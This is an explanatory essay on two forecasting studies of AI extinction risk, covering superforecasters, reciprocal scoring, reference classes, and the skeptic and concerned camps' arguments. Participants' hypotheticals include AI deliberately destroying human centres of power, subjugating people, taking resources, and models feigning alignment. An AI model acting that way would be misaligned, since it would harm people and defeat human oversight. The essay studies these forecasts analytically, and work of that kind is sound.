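# How AI risk skeptics and concerned experts argued in two forecasting studies

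## The two studies and the people in them

Forecasters and AI researchers disagree widely about whether AI could destroy humanity this century. Some think AI systems will outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking, and that people may then lose control of them. Others agree that such systems will probably arrive but think extinction by 2100 is very unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which works on forecasting methods, has run two studies of this disagreement. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which gathered forecasts from 169 people about AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats, and found the widest disagreement on AI. The second, held in April and May 2023 and described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), gave 22 people who disagreed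 about AI eight weeks to work out why. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of both studies, had spent much of his earlier career measuring how well people predict political events, and the studies use much of the vocabulary from that work.

### Superforecasters, reference classes and base rates

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The label comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. One team, the Good Judgment Project, identified its most skilled forecasters and gave their judgments extra weight. FRI's working definition, given in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of that competition, together with highly accurate forecasters from Good Judgment's later platform. Superforecasters earned their records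 on short-range questions, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that the competition's questions looked ahead between a few weeks and several months, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite an average of 214 days for the questions in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters.

Forecasters of this school usually begin with past cases. A commuter who wants to know whether tomorrow's 8:10 train will be late might look at the last 200 working days and find that it ran late on 20 of them. Those 200 days are the reference class, the set of past cases that the commuter groups tomorrow with. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, here 10%. But if snow is forecast, the commuter could use snowy mornings instead. The train ran late on six of the last eight, a base rate of 75%. Both figures are correct, so the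 commuter has to judge which class tomorrow belongs to and how much to trust a class with only eight cases.

The commuter's problem is much worse for forecasts about AI and extinction, because there is no earlier case of quite the same kind. Each forecaster has to pick a reference class that resembles the question in only some respects, and a good part of the argument in both studies was about that choice.

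### How the tournament worked

Tetlock's team first advertised the tournament under a different name, with a sign-up form titled *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. According to the form, subject-matter experts would work in teams with superforecasters, and participants would compete on the persuasiveness of their reasons as well as on accuracy. To find experts, the organisers approached existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two independent analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The advertised pay was $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

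The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The full tournament report lists the 80 experts as 32 in AI, 15 who study long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. FRI's forum series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two totals, as does the opening paragraph of a forum post on the AI questions that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar. But the table in that post has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 given in its opening paragraph. Matt Clancy, who used the tournament's pandemic forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), also puts the number of superforecasters at up to 89.

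The forecasting had four stages. Participants first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, so that each group saw the other's forecasts and reasons. Participants could make final revisions in the fourth stage, before the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. This sequence lets readers compare what participants thought on their own, after talking to their own group, and after talking to the other group.

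According to its announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI also offered payments for persuading others and bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also forecast accurately. Requiring accuracy as well makes sense, because a prize for persuasion alone would have gone to whoever argued best, even if they were wrong.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

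Paying participants for accuracy was harder. A forecasting tournament normally scores each probability against what happens. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that occurred scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that tournaments built this way are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Scoring is a further difficulty. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction, and if humanity survives, the scores barely separate low forecasts. If one forecaster put extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%,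 their Brier scores would be 0.0009 and about 0.00001. Lower is better, so the second forecaster would win, but by less than a thousandth of a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organisers would have to wait until 2100 to find out.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. On each of these questions, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and the other superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the two groups' actual forecasts scored higher. The organisers could calculate these scores as soon as the tournament closed.

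The argument for reciprocal scoring is that participants who must predict the judgment of a careful and well-informed panel, without being able to ask it, have few better methods than thinking the question through as carefully as the panel would. Members of Tetlock's team had tested this in a randomised experiment, and forecasts under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as forecasts under ordinary Brier scoring. But such an experiment can only use questions that are answered soon, and reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that are not.

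A more awkward problem is that, according to Hadshar, the score depended on participants' guesses about other people. A participant's own probability for 2100, the number now widely quoted, did not directly affect the score. Under this rule, a participant who saw something the rest had missed would gain nothing from it unless they also predicted that the rest would miss it.

Within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group for reciprocal scoring gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the five AI experts in the top fifth of theirs gave 0.24%. Someone who trusts reciprocal scoring will see this as a reason to favor the low estimates, and FRI allows for that reading in its post if reciprocal accuracy goes with accuracy in general. FRI also gives a good reason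 for caution. Superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known one another's views.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the tournament paper, adds that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk. Reciprocal scoring cannot show whether these proponents were also wrong about AI.

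### What the tournament found on AI

The tournament asked about two outcomes, both with a fixed definition. These were the final medians for AI by 2100, as Hadshar reports them:

| Outcome | What counts | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

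The experts in the table are only the AI specialists, 29 of whom answered on extinction and 30 on catastrophe. 88 superforecasters answered on both. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and between five and six times for catastrophe. "Extinction" is slightly broader here than in everyday use because it includes cases where a few thousand people survive. "Catastrophe" is much broader still. At today's population, it would mean about 800 million deaths in five years, after which the survivors might rebuild everything.

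A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group differ. Half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 3% or lower, and some of them gave forecasts similar to those of the superforecasters. Two of them in effect joined the superforecasters in the second study.

### The follow-up of 2023

Four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views. Some readers suspected that this was because the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that participants had encountered it among a dozen other questions, which may be too little exposure even for clever people. Other readers suspected that the experts talked mostly to people who already agreed with them.

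FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration, a format in which people on opposite sides of a dispute must state each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It dropped every subject except AI and asked far fewer people to give much more time. The core activities ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the study, published in *Risk Analysis*.

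The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and either the research team or fellow participants had found them careful in their reasoning and pleasant to work with. The organisers looked for the 11 concerned participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the study, and then also among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who know AI well, for instance at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. FRI had no tournament forecasts for the concerned group, so it chose people it expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%, though the lowest first answer among them was 4%.

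Before the discussions started, the skeptics received a reading list. It included Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, an essay series arguing that advanced AI could make this century decisive for humanity's future, and other texts that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no matching list of skeptical texts for the concerned participants. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

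Most of the exchange between the camps took place in writing, on an online forum with a forecasting platform attached. Moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in on the few occasions when the tone turned hostile. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with one member of the other camp. The two had to summarise each other's position and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers could be expected to change somebody's estimate of the risk. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. (Calls had been missing from the tournament, where the debate ran largely through comment threads.)

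Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the team turned roughly 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each, for a total of 33 questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four other questions. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was by 2030, and then how likely existential catastrophe would be if it occurred.

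The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Eighty hours of reading, calls and forum debate should have gone a long way towards giving the skeptics any exposure to the arguments they lacked, which helps address readers' suspicion that this was all they were missing. The hours do less to address the opposite suspicion, that concerned experts had seen too little of thoughtful skeptics, because the concerned participants spent well under half as much time.

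### Why the two sets of figures do not line up

The follow-up mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and did not ask about either of the tournament's outcomes. Both human extinction and an unrecoverable collapse count as existential catastrophes. In a collapse, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars, about a hundredth of the present level) or the population stays below one million. The collapse has to begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

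An event could meet one study's definition of a disaster but not the other's. If AI killed all but 4,000 people and their descendants repopulated the Earth, that would be an extinction under the tournament's definition but not an existential catastrophe under the follow-up's. If half a million people lived on as farmers for the next million years, that would be an existential catastrophe in the follow-up but not an extinction in the tournament. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would be a catastrophe only under the tournament's definition. One skeptic's first answer on existential catastrophe was as high as 3%, although everyone in that group had been below 1% on extinction a few months earlier. The change of definition may explain the higher answer, or the skeptic may have changed their mind.

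The way the groups were selected is an even stronger reason to keep the figures separate. Nobody picked the tournament's participants for their views on AI, so the gap between its experts and superforecasters was a finding. For the follow-up, FRI chose people from the two ends of opinion and left out the middle, so the gap resulted from how it selected them. The two camps' opening medians there, 25% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of 250, compared with a factor of eight in the tournament, but the increase is not evidence that opinion split further over the winter. The second group was also forecasting later, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when regulators and the public had begun to take notice of AI.

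### Who was in the room, and who was not

With 11 people in a camp, the median is the sixth-highest answer, and inviting one different person could have shifted it noticeably, especially among the concerned participants, whose first answers ranged from 4% to 65%. The follow-up shows which reasons intelligent people on each side give when pressed for weeks, but not how common those reasons are among AI researchers, and its percentages are poor evidence of what "experts" believe.

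People who worked for the funder recommended the first members of the concerned group, and the wider search drew on the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Worry about AI is common in that movement. This way of recruiting is defensible for a study of arguments, because FRI wanted people who could put the concerned case clearly. But people from one community are likely to have read the same essays and to share assumptions that a concerned researcher from elsewhere might reject. The tournament had the same problem to a lesser degree. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The expert figures cover experts of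 all kinds, including those on climate and nuclear war.

Nor do the camps divide neatly into forecasters and specialists. Two of the skeptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions. (When FRI later checked the tournament's resolved questions, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.)

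The label "skeptic" is the most misleading. It means only that someone gave a low probability to one extreme outcome by one date, and several skeptics objected to what it seemed to imply. One, under the alias Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another, Blake, put the opposing camp's name in scare quotes because Blake was also concerned about risk. The superforecasters in the tournament also took AI risk seriously. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when distributing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament.

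## The precedents concerned experts used: displaced species and growth accelerations

In the follow-up study, most people in both camps expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen to people afterwards. The concerned participants drew precedents from natural history and economic history, though people in both camps interpreted the economic history in different ways.

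### The species argument

In its forum summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute describes where the concerned group started from. The argument runs roughly like this:

- The arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent species to extinction. After humans arrived, most continents lost large mammals.
- An AI much more capable than people would stand to them roughly as people stood to those mammals.
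- So nobody should take it for granted that humanity would survive alongside such an AI.

This conclusion is modest enough that a skeptic could accept it and still put extinction at 0.1%, because someone can think survival overwhelmingly likely without taking it for granted. FRI describes the concerned view in stronger terms, calling humanity's prospects "grim" once AI is much more capable than we are. To support that claim, the argument needs a figure for "often" and a reason to think the figure carries over from mammals to people.

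Teshi, a concerned participant who put extinction at around 60%, used the comparison in a way that avoids some of this. Teshi did not claim to know how people would die. Teshi wrote that the default expectation was that people would lose control to a much more capable AI, whose aims would then shape the planet, much as human aims now shape most of its surface more than other mammals' aims do. The argument appeals partly because it supports a forecast without a story about how the disaster happens, which frustrated skeptics who wanted one.

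FRI also asked participants by what year they expected AI to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The skeptics' median date was about four centuries later than the concerned group's. Many skeptics therefore doubted that AI would reach that position this century, but not that it ever would. Some participants said this would not necessarily be bad. Humans in 2023 had enormous power over elephants, sparrows and cattle but had not wiped them out, so great power over another species does not necessarily lead to its extinction.

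### Which species to count

Suppose that settlers reach an imaginary island with 1,000 species of vertebrates, and that some of these species die out as a result.

| Reference class | Species before the settlers | Species lost | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammals | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All mammals | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All vertebrates | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but the real losses were also far heavier among large animals than small ones. All three rates describe the same island and the same settlers. Extinction looks like the normal result of meeting a cleverer species to someone who starts from the large mammals, but rare to someone who starts from all vertebrates.

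It is unclear which row people belong in. They are large mammals that breed slowly, which makes it hard for a species to replace its losses. But there are about eight billion of them, they live on every continent and they can eat almost anything, which makes them more like rats than mammoths. Unlike mammoths facing humans, people can also see some dangers coming, and they can study AI, argue about it and influence how it develops.

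Besides the choice of row, another difficulty is that the table counts many victims but only one newcomer. The real record has the same weakness, because nearly all the losses in it followed the arrival of humans. Many losses caused by one species reveal little about what a different newcomer would do. Chimpanzees, dolphins and crows are cleverer than most of the animals around them, and none has caused similar losses. A concerned participant could answer that those animals are only slightly cleverer than their neighbours, and that humans are the only known case of a large gap. That is a fair reply, but it leaves only one case in the reference class.

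Scientists also still disagree about how many of the large mammals died out because of humans and how many because of a changing climate. Any losses caused by climate change should be left out of the base rate.

The timescales also differ, since the record of humans displacing other species covers tens of thousands of years, and participants in 2023 were forecasting the next 77. If the island's large mammals had taken 1,000 years to suffer their 70% losses, at a steady rate, the chance that any given species died out within the first 77 years would be only about 9%. The concerned participants had an answer to this too, since they expected AI to improve and act much faster than any band of settlers. But the forecast then rests mainly on a view about the speed of AI, and the mammal precedent adds little support.

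The species record is still good evidence that a less capable group can die out without the more capable one intending harm. It is a poor source for a percentage, and the figure can be lower than people looking for one expect. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose.

### Cockroaches, indifference and machines made by people

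The skeptics mostly attacked the step from mammals to people, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote several of them. Blake used cockroaches as the example instead. People kill cockroaches in their homes, but Blake doubted that any society had ever tried to kill all of them, including the majority that live nowhere near people. Blake also thought that cockroaches were useful to humans, because life on Earth has evolved to be deeply interconnected, and that any advanced AI would become part of the same system.

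Gus thought an intelligent machine might not care about people at all, and might be as happy doing pure mathematics as getting rid of them. Gus still put the chance that such an AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and added that a few other skeptics would find this high. Flint asked why an AI would go to the trouble of exterminating people, and damage the Earth in the process, when it could subjugate them or cooperate with them on unequal terms. Blake wrote that "one need not defeat humanity to use it." Ash argued that violence is risky for whoever starts it, which is one reason predators choose their attacks carefully.

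Subjugation by AI would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe in this study. Cattle are far less intelligent than people but are in no danger of dying out. If AI kept several billion people in a similar position and the world economy kept running, the question would still resolve as "no". So a skeptic could expect a fairly bleak future and still give a very low forecast.

The cockroach is a convenient example, though, because it is small, breeds quickly and does well on what people throw away. Early hunters presumably had no plan to exterminate mammoths either, and hunted them for meat. People have also sometimes set out to eradicate something that was doing them serious harm, and they succeeded with smallpox. Vincent, on the concerned side, thought an early AI able to kill most people would see humanity as this sort of threat and would want to destroy human centres of power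 so that people could not retaliate.

The main rebuttal was that people could die as a side effect. Xander quoted the well-known line that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but has another use for your atoms, and added that it would also have other uses for everything else on the Earth's surface that people depend on. Riley expected that an AI willing to kill 60% of the population would not specifically care about sparing the rest. It might take all the energy and materials for itself, or build on such a scale that nobody could live around the construction. Vincent imagined an AI with a dull goal, such as adding money to a bank account. It would keep people around while they were useful and later stop providing for them.

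This is a good answer to Gus, because an indifferent AI could still be deadly. It also fits the history of many animals, which lost their land to farmers who had nothing against them. But the argument works only if the AI uses an enormous share of the planet. Human farming and building harmed animals that needed a lot of room, while cockroaches survived easily. An AI that built a few thousand more data centres would leave plenty of space for people, unlike one that took as much energy and material as it could get.

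Stella, another concerned participant, argued that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that AIs with more limited goals might be unable to stop it. Xander granted that an AI could obtain some of the Earth's resources by trading with people, but thought it would do better by taking them, especially early on, when it would most need them to expand into space. The history of mammals offers little support for either claim, because both are about the goals AI systems will have.

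The long-term survey suggests that the concerned group worried more about AI killing people deliberately than as a side effect. The group's median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 12% for intentional extinction and 3% for unintentional. The distinction is blurry, because an AI that killed people to clear land it wanted would be acting intentionally even if it bore them no ill will. Still, the cockroach reply seems to address a view many concerned participants held, that an advanced AI might have reasons to kill people deliberately.

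The skeptics' other reply was that humans will make AI, whereas mammoths did not make humans. One skeptic was sure that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, and said they would be upset in most situations if it did not. This skeptic expected the AI to be at least somewhat pro-human, because people would train it on human data and give it pro-human goals, and because it would descend from earlier AIs that had developed among human values.

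I find no equivalent of this in the species record, and it is probably the most important difference between the two cases.

Stella disputed how much comfort it offers. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking as the animal does. Similarly, a model trained on human data might imitate human behaviour without acquiring the motives behind it. The model could then behave differently from humans in situations unlike those in its training.

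The species argument also treats AI as a single newcomer with a single set of interests. Kim, a skeptic, thought that AIs with an interest in their own survival would want to stop anyone from developing deadlier AIs. Stella, asked to state the skeptics' best arguments, gave a fuller version. If AI improves smoothly, the most capable AI will have many near-equals with their own interests, and these AIs may prefer to keep existing social and economic systems going. Most extinction scenarios assume an AI far smarter than every other agent, including other AIs.

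### Growth as a precedent

Rosenberg and colleagues include the Industrial Revolution in a short list of historical reference classes that came up during the project, along with the growth that new technologies brought in other periods. They do not link it to either camp, and either could have used it. Economies that had grown very slowly for centuries began to grow much faster, so their past growth was a poor basis for predicting what came next. But the change took generations, so a skeptic could cite it as evidence that even the largest economic transformations are gradual.

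To test views on a much sharper acceleration, the study asked participants to forecast whether, in at least one year through 2070, inflation-adjusted world output would exceed its highest level in any earlier year since 1960 by more than 15%. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from slumps. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 95 the next year, that growth of almost 19% would not count because output would still be below its old peak.

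An economy growing at 15% a year would double in about five years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. The forecast would come true if growth exceeded 15% in a single year, but even that would be far outside experience. Vincent, summarising the skeptics' case from the concerned side, said such growth would take "truly extreme developments far beyond anything seen before". Wesley, also concerned, conceded that many reference classes count strongly against it.

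The concerned participants still thought it quite likely. Their median forecast was 43%, with a range from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, with a range from 0.1% to 11.2%, so the two groups' forecasts on this growth question did not overlap.

Participants gave much less weight to ordinary growth. They also forecast whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's forecast of catastrophe in either camp. Some noted that 4% growth had precedents, such as the internet boom of the late 1990s. A boom of that size could easily happen again without AI having become dangerous.

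### Why fast growth could mean more danger or less

It would be natural to expect people who fear AI to fear explosive growth as well. In fact, participants in both camps disagreed about what it would mean:

| If world output grew by over 15% in some year by 2070 | Concerned | Skeptics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe would be higher | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Risk would be lower | 6 | 2 | 8 |
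| No difference | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Almost all participants treated growth as a sign of what sort of world they would be living in, rather than as something that would itself kill or save people. Those who saw it as a bad sign thought that only very powerful AI could produce such growth, and that such AI is dangerous. One skeptic thought the growth might mean that AI had gained great influence before people had developed adequate controls. Hank, another skeptic, suggested that the world might be more exposed when something went wrong if everyone came to share the same AI technology.

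Those who saw such growth as a good sign reasoned that people would already have survived it. Xander thought a year of such growth would mean that humans had built AI at least as capable as themselves, and almost certainly far more capable, and had survived the year. Xander would then lower their estimate of catastrophe to perhaps 25%. Stella reasoned that people in such a world would have found a way to control the AI systems behind the growth.

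The definition of world output supports Stella's reading because it excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. If AI took over and covered the planet in factories, their output would not count, however fast it grew. From a positive answer, participants could therefore infer that humans had kept control of a good deal of very productive AI, at least up to that point, but they could infer nothing about the remaining years to 2100.

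The absence of growth can be bad news for the same reason. Take an imaginary participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and fast growth at 43%, and who would lower the first figure to 15% if the growth occurred. For these numbers to fit together, the participant must put catastrophe at about 33% if it does not occur. Futures without fast growth include some where AI progress stalls and everyone is fine, but also some where AI kills everyone before the boom shows up in the statistics. (FRI did not ask participants for this second conditional estimate, and worked it out from their other answers in the same way.)

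The group medians don't show most of the disagreement within each group. The concerned group's median forecast for catastrophe was 26% with fast growth and about 20% without it, but six of the 11 concerned participants thought fast growth would be a sign of lower risk. The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.5% with fast growth, although four of them would not have changed their forecasts.

The growth question was the most informative one in the study for the median concerned participant. FRI measured each question's value of information, meaning how much participants could expect the answer to change their own estimates, and compared it with that of a perfect question, which would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe. The growth question scored about 9% of this maximum for the median concerned participant and 0.02% for the median skeptic. Learning the answer would also be expected to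 widen the disagreement between the typical skeptic and the typical concerned participant, by about 5% on FRI's measure. Arguing about whether explosive growth is coming may therefore do little to settle whether AI is dangerous, unless both sides first agree on what that growth would show.

### Extending the trend lines

Several concerned participants relied less on past cases and more on the recent record of AI itself, extrapolating from its trend. This avoids having to choose a reference class of comparable cases, but it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue.

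Xander gave the most concrete version, saying that AI methods were becoming ten times as efficient every two years and that increased spending was adding another factor of ten. If both applied to the same two years, the effective computing power behind the leading models would grow a hundredfold in two years and ten-thousandfold in four. Xander linked this growth to usefulness, saying that language models had started to become useful for writing, coding and answering queries as their errors in predicting text became smaller. Pascal, also concerned, thought that extending the trends in computing was enough to reach dramatic conclusions about what AI could do.

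The skeptics accepted some of this. When FRI asked them for the other side's best arguments, Hank and James mentioned that AI had progressed faster than people expected, and James added that there was reason to think this would continue. The skeptics also did not object to trend lines in principle. Eve relied on rough estimates of current trends when forecasting the price of computing.

The skeptics questioned how much these trend lines measure. Computing power is an input, and a model's error in predicting text is far from a measure of its ability to overpower humanity. Gus thought that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs, not just scaled-up versions of existing models, to get beyond matching patterns. In follow-up interviews, two skeptics expected limited gains from reading text and said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people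 do. Skeptics also expected slow adoption to delay the effects of whatever AI could do in the laboratory.

Some concerned participants did not simply extrapolate past trends either. Ume agreed that more computing power alone would not turn existing models into superintelligence, but thought a clever combination of existing methods probably would if computing power kept rising as it had. This claim is more plausible than pure extrapolation but harder to check, because there is no chart of how close anyone is to finding the right combination.

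For a question about a break in the trend, participants estimated the chance that the computing power needed to match the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month before 2030. That would be much faster than Xander's tenfold gain in two years. The median estimate was about 15% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics. Nearly everyone agreed that such a drop would be a bad sign, since it would probably mean that AI was improving itself. If it had not happened by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of catastrophe only from 25% to about 23%, so steady progress, even if very rapid, would leave most of the disagreement in place.

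### When the precedents conflict

More generally, different reference classes suggest different starting points, and Wesley thought this should at least "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

The arithmetic supports Wesley's argument. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether to use a reassuring class of cases, which implies a 0.1% chance of extinction, or an alarming one, which implies 30%. If the forecaster gives the alarming class a weight of only 10%, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. Even if the reassuring class implied no risk, the forecaster would have to give the alarming class a weight of 1 in 300 or less to stay at or below the skeptics' opening median of 0.1%.

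This kind of averaging changes low forecasts by a much larger factor than high ones. The equally weighted average of 30% and 0.1% is about 15%, which is half the first forecast and 150 times the second.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. When FRI combined two people's views on how likely a crux was, it used the geometric mean of their odds, which gives very low probabilities more influence than a plain average does. For 0.1% and 30%, it gives about 2%, while the plain average is about 15%. There are arguments for using the geometric mean to pool different people's opinions, but for one person who does not know which class applies, the ordinary rules of probability require the plain average.

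A skeptic's best defence is to dispute the weights. A reference class shouldn't get a weight of 10% merely because someone has thought of it, since an imaginative pessimist could then raise any forecast at will. The weight should depend on how closely the cases resemble the new one, and the mammoths differ from us in several ways that matter. But to get down to 1 in 300, a skeptic has to be very sure that those differences are decisive, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence when there has been only one newcomer to learn from.

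Wesley did not want to rely on the alarming reference class either, and told Blake in a call that reference classes mattered less here than in most forecasts. Wesley preferred to argue directly about how AI would behave. Pascal likewise thought that base rates would help little if AI proved transformative enough to produce 15% growth. On either view, the species record could still be a reason to make an overconfident forecast less confident, but a forecast of 25% would have to be justified by arguments about AI itself.

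## Chains of steps, and which side must prove its case

When participants argued about AI itself rather than from precedents, most reasoned in steps, but the two camps counted different steps. Teshi wrote on the project's forum that a skeptic lists the events that would all have to happen for humans to go extinct, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them, which gives a low number. Teshi called this "default-success" and used "default-failure" for the approach of many concerned participants, who list the events that would all have to happen for humans to survive and multiply those probabilities, so survival comes out fairly unlikely.

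The skeptics described their own reasoning in much the same way. In Hank's list, someone would first have to create a superintelligence, which would then have to be misaligned or malevolent. Flint thought extinction would require a complex chain of events, with one of the worst possible outcomes at each step. Rosenberg and colleagues report that, in the survey at the end of the project, three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Yael, a concerned participant, summarized the skeptics' best argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that several things must all happen, and the concerned group's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

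### The two multiplications

Suppose extinction requires four things: someone builds an AI far more capable than people, it has goals that conflict with human survival, people fail to stop it, and it kills everyone. If each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which is close to the skeptics' opening median of 0.1%.

Now suppose survival requires three things: researchers find a way to give AI safe goals, the leading developers all use it, and governments stop anyone more reckless from building a dangerous system. A forecaster who is optimistic about every condition, giving each an 80% chance, would put the chance of survival at 0.8³, or about 51%, and the risk at 49%.

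Neither list looks unreasonable, but the risk can't be both 0.16% and 49%. Much of the gap comes from treating the steps as independent. Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For "people fail to stop it", 20% may be sensible in general but too low for a world where somebody has built a very capable AI with hostile goals, because such a world probably has weak safeguards. If the first step stays at 20% and each later one rises to 60%, the risk is 0.2 × 0.6³, or 4.3%, which is 27 times as high as 0.16%.

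The same correction lowers the risk in the survival calculation, because governments that restrain reckless developers probably also push the leading ones to be careful. In the extreme case, where the three conditions either all hold or all fail, survival has an 80% chance and the risk is 20%. If the four steps to extinction also happen together or not at all, the risk in that calculation is 20% too, so the gap between the two calculations in this example comes entirely from assuming independence.

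One step can also make another less likely. Kim, a skeptic, noted that a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate people, so it would be less likely to try even though it would be more likely to succeed. Pascal thought the link between steps made extinction more likely, since an AI able to kill 60% of humanity would be smart enough to wait until it was certain it could kill everyone.

### Missing routes and unforeseen futures

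A chain of four steps covers only one route to extinction, and there may be others. Ume, on the concerned side, suggested that a superintelligence might use many methods of killing at once, including a hundred that no human could think of. All those methods share the first three steps, so even if they made the last step certain, the risk would rise only from 0.16% to 0.8%. Routes that begin differently, such as people using AI to kill one another, would add more, but it would take about 420 independent routes of 0.16% each to reach 49%.

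The list of conditions for survival also leaves things out, mainly the chance of recovering after one of them fails. Wesley thought most of the danger came from two unsolved technical problems: supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and dealing with systems that only pretend to share their makers' aims. Wesley expected humanity to be fine if researchers solved both, and gave roughly even odds of that if they didn't. Applying those odds to the 49% would bring the risk down to about 24%. James, a skeptic, compared people's response to harmful AI to an immune system. Someone who expected that response to work nine times out of ten would put the risk at about 5%.

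The choice of default matters most for futures that nobody has described. This issue came up in a call between Wesley and Blake, who agreed that existing safeguards looked insufficient and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how someone with those views could put the risk at one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning a lot of probability to the countless possibilities that no one had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why that complexity would save people.

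Invented figures show how much depends on the answer. Suppose both people give a 70% probability to futures they can describe and 30% to futures that neither foresees. Both put the risk of extinction in the futures they can describe at 1%. If one assumes that humanity survives all the unforeseen futures, the total risk is 0.7%. If the other assumes that humanity dies out in half of them, the total is 15.7%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 22, even though both people agree on the risk in the futures they can describe.

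Wesley defended the darker default by pointing out that if you rearranged the atoms of the universe at random, people would not be alive in most of the arrangements. Anyone reasoning this way would have wrongly predicted extinction in every past century. Unforeseen futures start from the present world, where billions of people want to stay alive.

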